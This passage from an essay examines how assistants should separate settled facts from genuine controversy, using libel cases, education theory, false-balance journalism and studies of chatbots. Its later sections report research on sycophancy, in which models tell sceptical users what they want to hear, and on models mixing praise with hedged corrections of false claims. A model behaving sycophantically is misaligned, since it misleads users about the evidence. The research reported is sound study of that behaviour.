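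The judges illustrated their point with a study the association had relied on. It followed 316 babies with colic, without a control group, and found that their average crying fell from 5.2 to 0.65 hours a day within two weeks. This is evidence in the loosest sense, since the babies did cry less. But colic usually fades by itself, and parents tend to seek help when the crying is at its worst, so many of these babies would have improved anyway.

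That argument shows why "value judgement" is a misleading label here, even if it was a good reason to protect Singh. Weighing evidence does involve standards, but someone who rejects an uncontrolled study of a condition that goes away by itself isn't expressing a preference. He can explain what the study doesn't rule out, and the association would have to answer with a better study. An assistant asked whether chiropractic helps colic should therefore report what the controlled trials found and how good they were, rather than reply that people differ over what counts as evidence. It should also avoid Singh's phrase, because a literal-minded user may conclude that nobody has ever published a study.

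### Michael Mann and the hockey stick

Much of the disagreement over Singh's article was about whether he had accused anyone of dishonesty. A longer American case depended on the same question. Michael Mann, a climate scientist, helped produce the "hockey stick" graph, which shows past temperatures, estimated largely from tree rings and similar evidence, rising steeply in the twentieth century. In 2009 someone leaked emails from the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia, including some of Mann's correspondence, and critics said they revealed data manipulation.

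In July 2012 Rand Simberg wrote on the website of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, that the emails showed Mann had been deceptive. He accused Mann of misconduct and called him "the Jerry Sandusky of climate science". A jury had just convicted Sandusky, a football coach at Mann's university, Penn State, of sexually abusing children. Two days later Mark Steyn quoted Simberg on National Review's website, said he "has a point", and called the graph "fraudulent". Mann sued both writers and both publishers.

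In a 2016 ruling that it later amended, the D.C. Court of Appeals (2018) held that the Constitution protected anything the writers said about the soundness of Mann's methods and conclusions, but not false assertions that he had used deceit to manufacture his results. Simberg had written that the emails "revealed" this, and had demanded a "truly independent investigation", which implied that there were facts to find. The judges thought those assertions were provable. They noted that Penn State, a panel set up by the University of East Anglia, a House of Commons committee and the inspector general of the US National Science Foundation had all examined the emails and found no misconduct.

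Simberg's own writing shows the difference between criticising research and accusing a researcher of misconduct. Two months earlier, he had criticised the statistics behind the graph in a post called "The Death of the Hockey Stick?", without accusing Mann of wrongdoing. An editorial by Rich Lowry, National Review's editor, also escaped liability. Lowry wrote that "fraudulent" in polemics means "intellectually bogus and wrong", and he did not repeat the charges of deception. The judges said that Steyn's "fraudulent" would have been too ambiguous to support a lawsuit if it had been the only insult in his article.

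A post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, objected that the writers were mainly attacking Penn State's investigation, and that people must be free to doubt an official inquiry. That worry is reasonable, and the court said more than it needed to when it wrote, before a jury had heard the case, that the inquiries had "proved" the accusations false. But Simberg had not only called the inquiry feeble; he had also said what it should have found. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the writers' appeal in 2019. Justice Samuel Alito argued in a dissent, which Revolutions in Communication's *Mann climate documents* reproduces, that the Court should decide whether anyone can be liable for a subjective opinion on a scientific controversy. But whether Mann faked his results is hardly a subjective matter.

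The trial began in January 2024 and ended on 8 February with a verdict for Mann. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports that the jury awarded him $1 in compensation from each writer, plus punitive damages of $1,000 from Simberg and $1 million from Steyn. In March 2025 Judge Alfred Irving called the $1 million award "grossly excessive", and the D.C. Superior Court's *Final Judgment Order* (2025) reduced it to $5,000.

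Mann owed far more than he had won. According to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), Irving ordered him to pay about $530,000 in legal fees to National Review and $477,000 to Simberg, because the two had defeated some of his claims under a law against suits that stifle public debate. The Daily Pennsylvanian (2025) reported in November that Mann had settled with National Review, which gave up its fees in return for him dropping his appeal. Irving also found that Mann and his lawyers had "acted in bad faith" by giving the jury wrong figures for lost grant funding. Mann replied that neither he nor his lawyers did anything wrong, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Irving upheld the sanction for bad faith in January, in the D.C. Superior Court's *Order Denying Plaintiff's Motion to Reconsider* (2026).

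None of this settles whether the graph is right. The appeals court deliberately set aside the reports on its scientific validity, and the misconduct inquiries had avoided the subject too. An assistant would be wrong to cite the verdict as proof of the hockey stick or the sanction as evidence against it. The support for the graph comes from other teams, who have since found the same broad shape using different data and methods.

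An assistant can tell a disputed conclusion from an allegation of fraud by asking whether the claim could still be true if the scientist had made an honest mistake. That is possible for "The graph understates medieval warmth" but not for "Mann faked the graph". Testing the first claim takes tree rings and statistics, while testing the second takes emails and data files. When a user calls a study "fraudulent", the assistant may have to address both its accuracy and its honesty, because a study can be wrong without being dishonest, and a faked result occasionally turns out to be correct.

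### Why an assistant can't borrow the judges' restraint

The judges in Mann's case wrote that, for speech expressing scientific views, "the question is not who is right". That is a good rule for deciding whom to punish, but a user who asks an assistant whether people are warming the climate wants to know who is right. The evidence clearly shows that people are warming it.

Legally, the claims that humans are warming the planet and that they aren't are both protected ideas. So are the claims that one surfactant, Curosurf, saves more babies than another, Infasurf, and that chiropractic does nothing for asthma. An assistant that sorted claims as these judges did would present two views on all of them, even though the surfactant comparison was still disputed in 2011 and man-made warming was not.

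Lynch cited with approval a worrying example, *Arthur v. Offit* (2010), in which a vaccine-safety activist sued a vaccine scientist for telling a magazine that she lied. The judge dismissed her suit, partly because it could have drawn him into a "thorny and extremely contentious debate" about which side had the truth. He may have been wise to stay out, but many of the questions in that debate had already been answered.

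Judges do assess science when the law requires it. The Third Circuit noted that some false-advertising claims depend on whether a company's studies are reliable enough to support its slogan. We can therefore infer little from judges' restraint in libel cases about whether a question is answerable. Lynch's rule protects conclusions only on subjects with "legitimate ongoing scientific disagreement", which is the condition an assistant needs. He didn't need to explain how to recognise legitimate disagreement to decide the surfactant case, and he didn't do so.

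### What teachers should present as controversial

Teachers have to decide in advance, for whole classes, whether to present a question as controversial and set out several answers without endorsing any, or present it as settled and try to show pupils which answer is right. Philosophers of education have proposed three criteria for making this choice.

In *Controversial Issues and the Curriculum* (1981), Robert Dearden proposed an epistemic criterion, by which a matter is controversial if people can hold contrary views on it without those views being contrary to reason. By "reason" he meant roughly the knowledge, standards and methods of checking that are publicly available at the time, so better evidence can settle a question that was once controversial. He rejected the simpler behavioural criterion, by which a question is controversial if people in fact disagree about it, because a few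 people insisting that the earth is flat would be enough to make its shape controversial.

Michael Hand defended this criterion in *What Should We Teach as Controversial?* (2008) by arguing that schools should above all teach children to think rationally, which includes believing what the evidence and arguments support. A teacher who presents a matter as undecided, while knowing that the reasons on one side are decisive, teaches pupils that they may disregard those reasons.

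In *The Political Classroom* (2015), which draws on their research in American high schools, Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy want students to practise democracy by deciding together how to live. They leave factual questions to the evidence, but they consider a policy question open if it is being contested in politics, for instance on ballots, in legislatures and courts, or in the demands of political movements. Hess had earlier described questions as "tipping" when they move from open to settled or back again, as women's suffrage once did. Hand discusses another political criterion, under which a moral question is closed if the basic values of a liberal democracy already settle it.

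An assistant faces the same choice as a teacher, though most of its users are adults who can leave whenever they like. It usually has to choose without knowing much about the person asking.

### Vaccines, wages and slavery

Whether vaccines cause autism is controversial on the behavioural criterion, because many people believe they do, but not on the epistemic criterion. Anders Hviid and colleagues (2019), in *Measles, Mumps, Rubella Vaccination and Autism*, followed 657,461 Danish children and found that those who had the MMR vaccine were no more likely than the others to be diagnosed with autism. Researchers have studied this vaccine most closely because the scare began with it, but studies of the mercury-based preservative once common in other vaccines have also found no link.

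Hess and McAvoy would reach the same answer as long as they didn't apply their political test to factual questions. If they did, the result would be very different. In November 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention changed its website to say that "vaccines do not cause autism" was not an evidence-based claim, because studies had not ruled out the possibility. Officials had made the question a bigger political issue without producing a study that showed a link. No study can exclude every conceivable effect, so requiring that would leave every medical question open forever. An assistant should say that vaccines don't cause autism, explain what the studies covered, and mention the agency's statement if the user asks about it.

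The employment effect of a $15 minimum wage is controversial on all three criteria, though for different reasons. Politicians disagree about it, and would probably go on disagreeing even if economists found the answer. It meets the epistemic criterion because careful studies of one policy in California found effects ranging from a small loss of jobs to a small gain. Dearden's wording limits the disagreement to reasonable views. A modest loss and no loss are both reasonable, but the claim that the raise would abolish half of all jobs is contrary to reason, and an assistant needn't include it for balance.

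Hess and McAvoy would add that whether to raise the wage is a clearly open policy question, which could stay open even after economists settled how a raise affects employment.

Almost everyone now agrees that slavery was wrong, so the behavioural criterion treats the question as settled, but only for as long as people keep agreeing. Under that criterion, an American teacher in the 1850s would have had to give both sides. Hess and McAvoy's test of political life would probably have required the same, since slavery was a main subject of dispute in Congress, the courts and the parties. Hand's version settles the question today, because equal liberty rules out owning people, but it would have been less help in a country whose constitution protected slaveholders.

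The epistemic criterion requires us to look at the arguments. Aristotle thought some people were slaves by nature because they could not deliberate for themselves, but the people who were actually enslaved could. The Virginian writer George Fitzhugh claimed in the 1850s that slaves lived better than factory workers in the North. Even if some had, that would not have justified selling their children or hunting them down when they left. Defenders of slavery had to rely on either false claims about the people they enslaved or the premise that those people's interests hardly counted, which they would never have accepted about themselves.

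"Slavery was wrong" is still a value judgement as defined here, because facts about slavery can't show it was wrong without a moral premise, such as that everyone's suffering matters. Someone who rejected every such premise would not be making a factual mistake. But, as with "Genocide is wrong", this doesn't mean an assistant should balance the claim with opposing views. A value judgement needs moral reasons to support it, and those reasons can be overwhelming. If asked whether slavery was wrong, an assistant should say yes. If a student asks how slaveholders defended it, the assistant should describe their arguments accurately, as history, and can explain where they fail.

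### Who decides that a moral question is closed?

Someone has to decide which moral questions are as settled as slavery, and people have often been confidently wrong about this. Sex between men was a crime in England until 1967, and for much of the preceding century respectable people there considered its wrongness beyond discussion. An assistant built on their opinion would have condemned sex between men as plainly as today's assistants condemn slavery.

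Hand took up the same question in *Should We Teach Homosexuality as a Controversial Issue?* (2007). He examined the arguments that gay sex is immoral, found that they all failed, and concluded that schools should teach that it isn't wrong. Many religious parents would reply that he had merely declared their beliefs unreasonable, and that a state school has no right to do so. Hand can answer that he gave his reasons and that the parents are free to rebut them. Still, he is asking teachers to act on his own judgment of the arguments, and the parents have no say in that judgment.

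The difficulty is greater for an assistant than for a school. Parents can complain to a school or vote for a different school board, but users can't vote out the company that trains an assistant. That company's decision may also affect hundreds of millions of people in countries with very different moral traditions. Its staff may share a political outlook and mistake their agreement for evidence that the arguments are strong.

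Leaving every moral question open would also be a decision that nobody elected the company to make. Its assistant would have to present the case for slavery as one reasonable view among several, which would give users a false impression of how good that case is.

A developer can at least make its judgments more reliable by writing out the best case for the other side and checking what that case depends on. The defence of slavery depends on contempt for the enslaved. But opponents and defenders of abortion can agree about the biology and about the equality of everyone already born, and still disagree about what we owe a fetus. An assistant should therefore present both positions on abortion, even if its developers are sure of their own.

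The developer can also look for agreement among people who disagree about most other things. Socialists and free-market economists, Catholics, Muslims and atheists condemn slavery for partly different reasons, so their agreement is unlikely to come from one group's politics. Agreement can't prove a moral claim, but it is a useful check on the developer's belief that its own arguments are decisive. How good the check is depends on who is consulted. A survey of American senators, clergymen and newspaper editors in 1860 would have shown that respectable people disagreed about slavery, but it would have left out the nearly four million people who were enslaved.

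## False balance: settled facts presented as disputes

Deciding that a question is settled does little good if the answer then presents it as a dispute. Writers who do this usually mean well, but they apply a rule of fairness that suits value judgements, such as whether abortion is wrong, to a question that evidence has already answered. The best-known example is American newspaper coverage of climate change in the 1990s.

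### Newspapers and the cause of global warming

Boykoff and Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as bias*, studied news stories about global warming in four leading American newspapers: the Los Angeles Times, the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal and the Washington Post. They found 3,543 stories from 1988 to 2002, leaving out opinion columns and letters, and analysed a random sample of 636. In that sample, 340 stories dealt with whether human activity was contributing to the warming:

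- 52.65 percent gave roughly equal attention to the view that it was and the view that natural fluctuations explained everything.
- 35.29 percent reported both views but emphasised the human contribution.
- 6.18 percent emphasised doubts about the human contribution.
- 5.88 percent presented only the human contribution.

Boykoff and Boykoff compared these stories with the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. They thought the 35.29 percent of stories came closest to the science, even though those stories mentioned the dissenters. A story can therefore report a minority view without false balance, as long as readers can tell that it is a minority view.

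A 1995 Washington Post article shows what the balanced stories were like. It described the fears of the president of the Maldives, which rising seas could flood, and then quoted a London weather forecaster who expected people to regard the greenhouse theory as "the biggest scientific gaffe of the century". The quoted passage did not include how many scientists agreed with him.

Reporters had a practical reason to write this way. A reporter with a deadline and no training in climatology can't work out which expert is right, but can quote one from each side. Boykoff and Boykoff cite Dunwoody and Peters, who called balance "a surrogate for validity checks".

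People who want a settled question to look open can exploit this habit. In 1998 someone leaked a draft plan by industry opponents of climate action, who had met at the American Petroleum Institute's office in Washington. They proposed to recruit scientists who shared their views and train them in public relations. One of their measures of success was the percentage of news articles that raised questions about climate science. A newspaper that always printed both sides would have helped raise that percentage, even if no one there doubted the science.

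The coverage also got worse as the evidence grew stronger. In 1988 and 1989 most stories emphasised the human contribution, but from 1990 balanced stories became the norm. Boykoff and Boykoff attribute this change to the growing political fight over climate policy and to a small group of sceptics who became regular sources.

They may be too hard on some of the early stories, though. The IPCC said in its first report, in 1990, that the warming so far was about as large as natural variability could produce. It did not find a discernible human influence on the climate until its second report, in 1995. A reporter who wrote in 1991 that scientists could not yet tell how much of the observed warming was natural may have been describing an open question fairly. That defence was much weaker by 2002.

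Boykoff and Boykoff also examined 367 stories about what to do, and found that 78.20 percent gave roughly equal attention to courses of action ranging from voluntary and cautious to mandatory and urgent. They counted this as bias too, because scientists had called for immediate, mandatory action. The blog post *Boykoff revisited* (2008), on Inkstain, objects that this confuses scientific findings with what people ought to do about them. That seems right, because climate scientists can say what a given cut in emissions would achieve, but whether governments should compel people to make it depends partly on who would pay and how much we owe to future generations. So the first figure, 52.65 percent, is much better evidence of false balance than the second.

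Discover's *Why Was U.S. Science Scared to Challenge ExxonMobil?* describes a follow-up in which Max Boykoff found that the newspapers ran fewer balanced stories in 2005 and 2006, and that their coverage no longer differed significantly from the scientific consensus.

### What readers conclude from two sides

These counts show what newspapers printed, but we need experiments to find out how that affected readers. Dixon and Clarke (2013), in *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, randomly assigned 327 people to read an article that presented claims for and against a link between vaccines and autism, only claims against it, only claims for it, or an unrelated topic. People who read the balanced article were less certain that vaccines don't cause autism and more likely to believe experts were divided. The statistical analysis suggests they became less certain because they thought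 the experts disagreed.

*The effect of falsely balanced reporting of the autism-vaccine controversy* (2013) describes a similar experiment with 320 undergraduates. Those who read the balanced article were also less likely to say they would have their future children vaccinated. This is weak evidence about vaccination rates, because few undergraduates will face that decision soon and many will have forgotten the article by then. But it does suggest that false balance can affect what readers intend to do, as well as mislead them about what experts think.

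An obvious remedy is to tell readers how many experts take each side. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested this under conditions that should have made it work. He showed people a statement about economics and a table showing what percentage of a panel of leading economists agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. Some people saw only the table. Others also saw two comments, labeled as coming from one economist who agreed and one who disagreed. The 393 participants left after exclusions each saw one of four statements.

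The economists largely agreed on two of the statements. For example, 93 percent agreed and 2 percent disagreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than rules such as fuel-economy standards for cars. People who saw the two comments thought there was less agreement on these statements than people who saw only the table did, although both groups saw the same numbers. Those who saw the comments were also less likely to think that the experts agreed enough to guide government policy.

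The economists were divided on the other two statements, and the comments made little difference there. One statement was that a higher federal minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs. 38 percent of the panel agreed, 36 percent disagreed and the rest were uncertain. Two opposing comments represent that split fairly, but the same layout misleads people about the carbon tax because it gives the 2 percent as much room as the 93 percent.

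The dissenting comment on the carbon tax also doesn't contradict the statement that a carbon tax is the cheaper of the two policies. The economist who wrote it called both policies ineffective and said that no sufficient carbon tax was feasible worldwide, which may be true whichever policy is cheaper. Someone looking for a quotation from the other side can easily end up with an objection to a different claim.

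Koehler found a similar effect in three experiments with films. Participants saw how many positive, mixed and negative reviews a film had received, and estimated its overall score. When they also read excerpts from the most positive and most negative reviews, they were worse at telling the well-reviewed films from the mediocre ones. The effect was fairly small in two experiments and larger in the third, where participants had to rate each excerpt and so were unlikely to skip any. Koehler suspects the effect would be stronger in ordinary news stories, where a quotation attracts more attention than a background statistic.

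He suggests several explanations without choosing between them. One is that people don't discount evidence enough even when they know how it was chosen. In an older experiment he cites, people watched an interview with a sadistic prison guard. They knew the researchers had chosen him because he was unusually cruel, but they still generalised from him to other guards. Similarly, a reader may know that the sceptic in an article belongs to a tiny minority and still finish it thinking the experts are split.

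Imundo and Rapp (2022), in *When fairness is flawed*, report a more encouraging result from three experiments on climate change. Reading a contrarian view lowered people's estimates of expert agreement, even when the consensus view appeared beside it and whether or not the contrarian was an expert. But people who then read a statement about where the weight of evidence lay showed no such drop, and some of their beliefs moved closer to the evidence. Rapp says that when readers are reminded of the consensus, "they take that up and they use it" (Northwestern University, 2022).

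These results and Koehler's can both be true because the two studies make different comparisons. Imundo and Rapp show that a contrarian view does less harm when a statement about the evidence follows it. Koehler shows that a count of experts informs people better without opposing comments beside it. Writers will therefore usually inform readers better by leaving out a fringe view, but if they have to report one, they should say how little support it has.

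People's reactions also depend on what they already believe. Koehler avoided this by choosing subjects on which few participants were likely to have strong views. Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker found that falsely balanced climate coverage lowered people's estimates of the scientific consensus, especially among strong supporters of free markets.

This is a reason for assistants to avoid the common habit of answering a settled question and then adding a paragraph that begins "However, some people believe". If a user asks whether vaccines cause autism, she learns little about vaccines from that paragraph and may come away thinking that doctors disagree. If she says that her sister believes it, the assistant has to discuss the belief. It can explain where the scare came from and what later studies found, which presents the belief as a claim that researchers have tested rather than as one side of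 a debate.

### "Due" impartiality

British broadcasters must be impartial by law, so they can't solve the problem of false balance by abandoning balance. The code of their regulator, Ofcom, requires "due impartiality" in news, where "due" means adequate or appropriate to the subject and nature of the programme. Broadcasters therefore don't have to give every view equal time or represent every argument. The code doesn't specify how much time a particular view deserves, so editors have to know enough about the subject to decide.

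In 2011 the BBC Trust, which then governed the BBC, published a review of the impartiality of the broadcaster's science coverage. The geneticist Steve Jones, who wrote it, praised much of the coverage but criticised the BBC for applying its impartiality guidelines too rigidly, which gave marginal opinions undue attention. He imagined an item in which a mathematician says that two and two make four, a campaigner insists on five, and the presenter concludes that the answer is about four and a half but that the debate continues.

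Koehler notes that the BBC responded with workshops for reporters. He also quotes the Trust's 2014 conclusion that programme-makers should try to establish "where the weight of scientific agreement may be found" and make it clear to audiences. This takes more work than finding a guest from each side, because a producer has to read a scientific assessment, or ask several people who have, before deciding whom to invite and how to introduce them.

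The workshops did not prevent a serious lapse on Today, BBC Radio 4's morning news programme. In February 2014, Today had interviewed Lord Lawson, a former Chancellor of the Exchequer who chaired a think tank sceptical of climate policy, alongside Sir Brian Hoskins, a professor of meteorology. The BBC later upheld a complaint that the item gave Lawson's views on climate science the same weight as Hoskins's. In August 2017, the programme invited Lawson back on his own.

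Ofcom (2018) printed a transcript of that interview. Al Gore had appeared earlier in the programme to promote a film, and the producers wanted Lawson to give another view on the economics of renewable energy. That was reasonable, because the cost and merits of energy policy were open to debate. But Lawson soon moved on to the science. He said that "all the experts" agreed there had been no increase in extreme weather events, and that the IPCC conceded this. He then said official figures showed that the average world temperature had declined slightly over the past ten years. The presenter replied, "Well, which is an argument on both sides," and returned to solar power.

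Both statements were false. The first was about what experts think, and anyone could have checked it in the IPCC's reports. By calling the exchange an argument on both sides, the presenter treated a mistake about temperature records as a point of view.

The BBC told Ofcom that it had invited Lawson to discuss policy, not science. According to Press Gazette, Ofcom replied that the BBC should have expected him to stray into science and prepared the presenter to challenge him and provide context. Ofcom ruled that the programme had breached the rule requiring due accuracy and due impartiality in news. BBC News' *BBC climate change interview breached broadcasting standards* notes that this was Ofcom's first finding against the BBC since it took over as regulator in 2017. The European Audiovisual Observatory's summary adds that Ofcom was particularly concerned because Lawson had caused the same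 problem on the programme in 2014.

The complaints to Ofcom also covered what Lawson said about the economics of energy policy, but The Press and Journal's *BBC Radio 4 Today programme found in breach of broadcasting rules* lists only his two statements about science as breaches. So the ruling still allows broadcasters to interview people who oppose climate policy, but makes them responsible for noticing when a guest moves from a question of policy to a question of fact, which can happen mid-sentence.

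The BBC also avoided breaching a separate rule about correcting mistakes, because it published an article the same day identifying errors in the interview, and the Today programme examined some of Lawson's claims the next morning. An assistant can rarely correct a falsely balanced answer this way. A user who has closed the window won't see a correction the next day, so the assistant has to get the balance right the first time.

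### Due weight on Wikipedia

Wikipedia's volunteer editors, many of them anonymous, can't be expected to settle scientific questions themselves. Under its neutrality policy, they should instead represent the significant views that reliable sources have published, in proportion to each view's prominence in those sources, regardless of how many editors or members of the public hold it. Editors should normally state an uncontested fact from a reliable source plainly, without "according to". In the policy's own example, the main article on the Earth doesn't present the modern belief in a flat Earth as an alternative view, although that belief has a separate article.

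Under this approach, an editor asks which view the best sources support, and how strongly, instead of which view is true. An editor with no medical training can often find this out by reading a few recent reviews and statements from medical bodies. The editor still has to decide which sources are reliable on the subject, and whether a view has enough support to count as that of a significant minority.

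Even a rule designed to prevent false balance can reproduce it if an editor relies on the wrong sources. Most people in the 1990s would have called the Washington Post a reliable source. But an editor who weighed the two views on global warming by the space that the Post and its competitors gave them would have concluded that scientists were evenly divided, and would have copied the newspapers' false balance into an encyclopedia. Wikipedia partly avoids this by preferring scholarly sources for scientific claims.

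The problem is greater for an assistant. A language model learns from text in which people argue about disputed-sounding claims far more often than they repeat boring ones. It could therefore learn to weigh each side by how often people argue for it rather than by the evidence. An assistant that can search the web runs the same risk whenever it summarises the results. Finding five articles for a claim and four against it is very weak evidence unless someone has checked what kind of articles they are.

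Due weight can give too little space to a correct new idea, because such an idea starts with few supporters. An editor who followed the policy in the 1980s would have given little space to the idea that bacteria cause most stomach ulcers, which turned out to be right. The policy is still reasonable for an encyclopedia, since its editors have no good way of telling such an idea from the many wrong ones that look similar. An assistant can reduce the problem by saying how strong the evidence is as well as how many experts accept the idea. In the ulcer example, it could have said that few gastroenterologists believed the new idea but that the early results deserved larger trials.

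### Five chatbots and misleading health questions

There is less evidence about false balance in assistants than in newspapers, and the most widely reported study, *Generative artificial intelligence-driven chatbots and medical misinformation* (BMJ Open, April 2026), is easy to misread. In February 2025, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues put 50 questions to each of five chatbots: Google's Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. The questions were split evenly among cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Two experts in each subject rated the answers.

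HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* (2026) reports that 49.6 percent of 250 chatbot answers were problematic, including 19.6 percent that were highly problematic. According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions "somewhat" or "highly" problematic*, the raters paid particular attention to false balance, which means putting scientific and unscientific claims on the same level regardless of the evidence.

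But the 49.6 percent combines false balance with other faults. An answer counted as problematic if it could plausibly lead a layperson without professional guidance to an ineffective treatment or to harm. An answer could do that through a plain error or a missing warning, without presenting a second view.

Tiller and colleagues also wrote their questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation. The Nightly's *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope* gives as examples whether 5G causes cancer and how much raw milk to drink for health benefits. The first is a direct question about a claim, so a chatbot can answer no. The second assumes that raw milk has special benefits, so to answer well, a chatbot has to reject that assumption first.

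That difference may help explain why the chatbots in the audit did better than expected on closed questions, which often had one correct answer, while open-ended questions produced 40 of the highly problematic answers, about four in five. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer, and worst on stem cells, athletic performance and nutrition. Official bodies have published a great deal about vaccines and cancer in reply to common myths, whereas much of what people read about stem-cell treatments and sports supplements comes from sellers.

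The answers sounded confident and contained few caveats. Such answers can still show false balance, which people associate with hedging, because a chatbot can confidently describe a debate that doesn't exist. The sentence "Oncologists and naturopaths take different approaches to this tumour" has no hedging, and it could lead to a patient's death.

Tiller and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may have overstated how often problems occur, because most real questions aren't adversarial, and that commercial chatbots change quickly. All five companies have replaced the models they offered in February 2025. The audit is good evidence that widely used chatbots could fail badly then on the kind of questions it asked, but we can't tell from it how often today's assistants fail, or how much of the failure is false balance.

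### When the user doubts the science

Many researchers worry about sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell people what they seem to want to hear. If a user says "I think this is overblown" about a settled question, a sycophantic model could respond by presenting the consensus as just one view.

*Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, 2026) tested this on three small open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B). The questions covered climate change, vaccine safety and evolution. Some asked about an established fact, such as whether human activity has caused most of the warming since 1950, and others presented a common myth as the user's own belief. Cheon kept the question the same while changing the user's attitude from neutral to concerned, mildly sceptical and strongly sceptical, and collected 135,000 answers.

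An automated judge found almost no false balance in any model's answers, whatever the user's attitude. Because its scores barely changed, Cheon also counted phrases that assert the consensus, hedge, or present two sides. On climate change, Llama's rate of consensus phrases nearly tripled, from 0.066 with a neutral user to 0.185 with a strongly sceptical one, while its rates of hedging and two-sided phrases hardly changed. Qwen's rate of consensus phrases rose moderately, although its tone became softer. Mistral's rate stayed almost the same.

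Counting phrases is a crude measure, because a model can write "scientists agree" three times without giving a better answer. Cheon therefore had another judge compare pairs of Llama's answers to the same question. It picked the answer given to the sceptic as more assertive in 63.6 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent expected by chance, so the shift was real but smaller than a threefold increase suggests.

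Cheon also trained a simple classifier to tell from the models' internal activity whether the user was neutral or strongly sceptical. It was always right for Llama and Qwen, but only 72 percent of the time for Mistral. Cheon concludes that Mistral held its position mainly because it barely detected the doubt.

Llama's rebuttals of vaccine myths, however, became slightly weaker when the user was sceptical, whereas its rebuttals of climate myths had become stronger. When Cheon kept up the pressure for five turns, Llama rebutted myths more firmly but asserted established climate facts less firmly. Its average hardly moved, so a developer looking only at the average would have missed both changes. The five-turn test used few questions, and Cheon doesn't claim to have measured the size of these effects precisely.

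All three models are tiny by current standards, and Cheon leaves open whether larger commercial models behave the same way. Still, in single answers the three models didn't present "both sides" when they could have, which is evidence against the idea that language models naturally respond to a doubtful user with false balance.

### Corrections that readers don't notice

An assistant can correct a false claim and still leave the user believing it. *Pushback in a Haystack* (October 2026), by researchers at the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI and other institutions, examines how this happens. The researchers took false statements from a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and gave them in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba to seven models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.5.

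In some prompts, the user asked whether the statement was true. In others, the user mentioned the statement while asking for something else. For example, a student preparing for an exam wanted search terms related to it, or a professor wanted academic papers. The statement might come from a friend, a teacher, a textbook or the professor's own research.

When the user wanted search terms or papers, the models objected to the false statement in 65.3 percent of their answers. They objected less often when the statement came from a textbook than when it came from a friend. In 29.4 percent of all these answers, the model mixed its objection with agreement or praise, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 60.1 percent of its answers. Most models tended to agree first and object later.

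The objections were often indirect. One English example is the phrase "is increasingly viewed as an oversimplification". A student who reads this about a false statement will probably conclude that the statement is roughly right, or that it used to be respectable and some experts still defend it. This misleads the student much as a falsely balanced article would, even though the model hasn't set out two sides.

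The researchers then tested this on 300 English, German and Chinese speakers. Each participant rated the accuracy of several false statements, read a model's answer to the student's request about each one, and rated the statements again. Depending on the group, the answers contained an explicit correction, an indirect one, agreement followed by an indirect correction, or only agreement.

Among the English and German speakers, only explicit corrections reliably improved the ratings, and even these often failed. English speakers called the false statement inaccurate in only 46.7 percent of their ratings after an explicit correction, compared with 28.7 percent after an indirect one. The German figures were similar. Among the Chinese speakers, only answers that agreed first and then objected indirectly significantly improved the ratings. The researchers don't know why, and the Chinese group was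 also better educated, so this result isn't enough to conclude that Chinese readers prefer such corrections.

The poor results are partly due to the length of the models' answers, which averaged 46.7 lines. Only two or three of those lines contained an objection, so a participant looking for search terms could easily have skipped them. The participants were paid online workers, many with experience of this kind of task, and a student in a hurry might notice even less.

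### One false claim, asked about in three ways

The three studies of assistants mostly tested different kinds of request, which helps explain why they appear to disagree about how serious the problem is. Suppose three people have heard that the MMR vaccine causes autism. One asks, "Does the MMR vaccine cause autism?" Another writes, "I think they're hiding something about the MMR vaccine. Does it cause autism?" The third, a student, writes, "My teacher said the MMR vaccine causes autism. Which papers should I look up for my exam?"

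Cheon compared requests like the first two and found that adding doubt did not make small models switch to false balance. *Pushback in a Haystack* compared requests like the first and the last, and found that most of the models corrected an error less often when the user wanted something else. Tiller and colleagues mixed direct questions with loaded ones and rated the answers for any potential harm, so their 49.6 percent and Cheon's near-zero scores can both be right. The two studies also used different models, and none of the three used a sample of real conversations.

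Language models can probably state a famous scientific consensus when asked about it directly, even by a sceptic. They are less reliable when the request assumes a false claim. A developer who tests an assistant only with questions like "Is climate change real?" will therefore overestimate its reliability. How often current assistants commit outright false balance in ordinary use is unknown, because none of these studies measured it.

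*Pushback in a Haystack* also tested a simple remedy, making each model begin its answer with the words "Wait a minute." The models then objected to false statements more often, in some cases as often as when someone asked directly whether the statement was true. But some of them also began to object to true statements, as we should expect from a rule that encourages disagreement without improving the model's knowledge.

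The student needs a correction she will see, so an assistant could begin, "Your teacher's statement is wrong. Large studies have found that the MMR vaccine doesn't cause autism," and then recommend the Danish study by Hviid and colleagues. If she wants to know why people believed it did, the assistant can add the 1998 paper that started the scare and say that the journal retracted it. She would still get her reading list, and she would know before the exam which papers to believe.

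## Opinions stated as facts

Stating an opinion as fact is the opposite mistake to false balance. It is often harder to notice because the opinion looks just like the accurate sentences around it.

### Five ways to do it

Suppose a user asks whether her state should abolish the death penalty, and the assistant answers, "Yes. The death penalty is wrong." This is the plainest form of the error. People who agree on every fact about capital punishment still disagree about whether a murderer can deserve to die, and the assistant has taken one side without telling her that the disagreement exists.

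An assistant can state an opinion as fact with a single loaded word. If it writes "Your state last used this barbaric practice in 2018", a user who only wanted the date also gets the assistant's opinion of the practice.

An answer can be one-sided without using evaluative words. An assistant asked about the death penalty could list only wrongful convictions, the high cost of capital trials and racial disparities in sentencing. Every sentence might be accurate, but the user would not learn that many supporters of the death penalty think it is the only just response to the worst murders.

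A ranking can sound like a measurement without stating its criteria. "Your state has the third-worst justice system in the country" could be based on executions, wrongful convictions, prison conditions or some mixture of them, and each would probably produce a different order.

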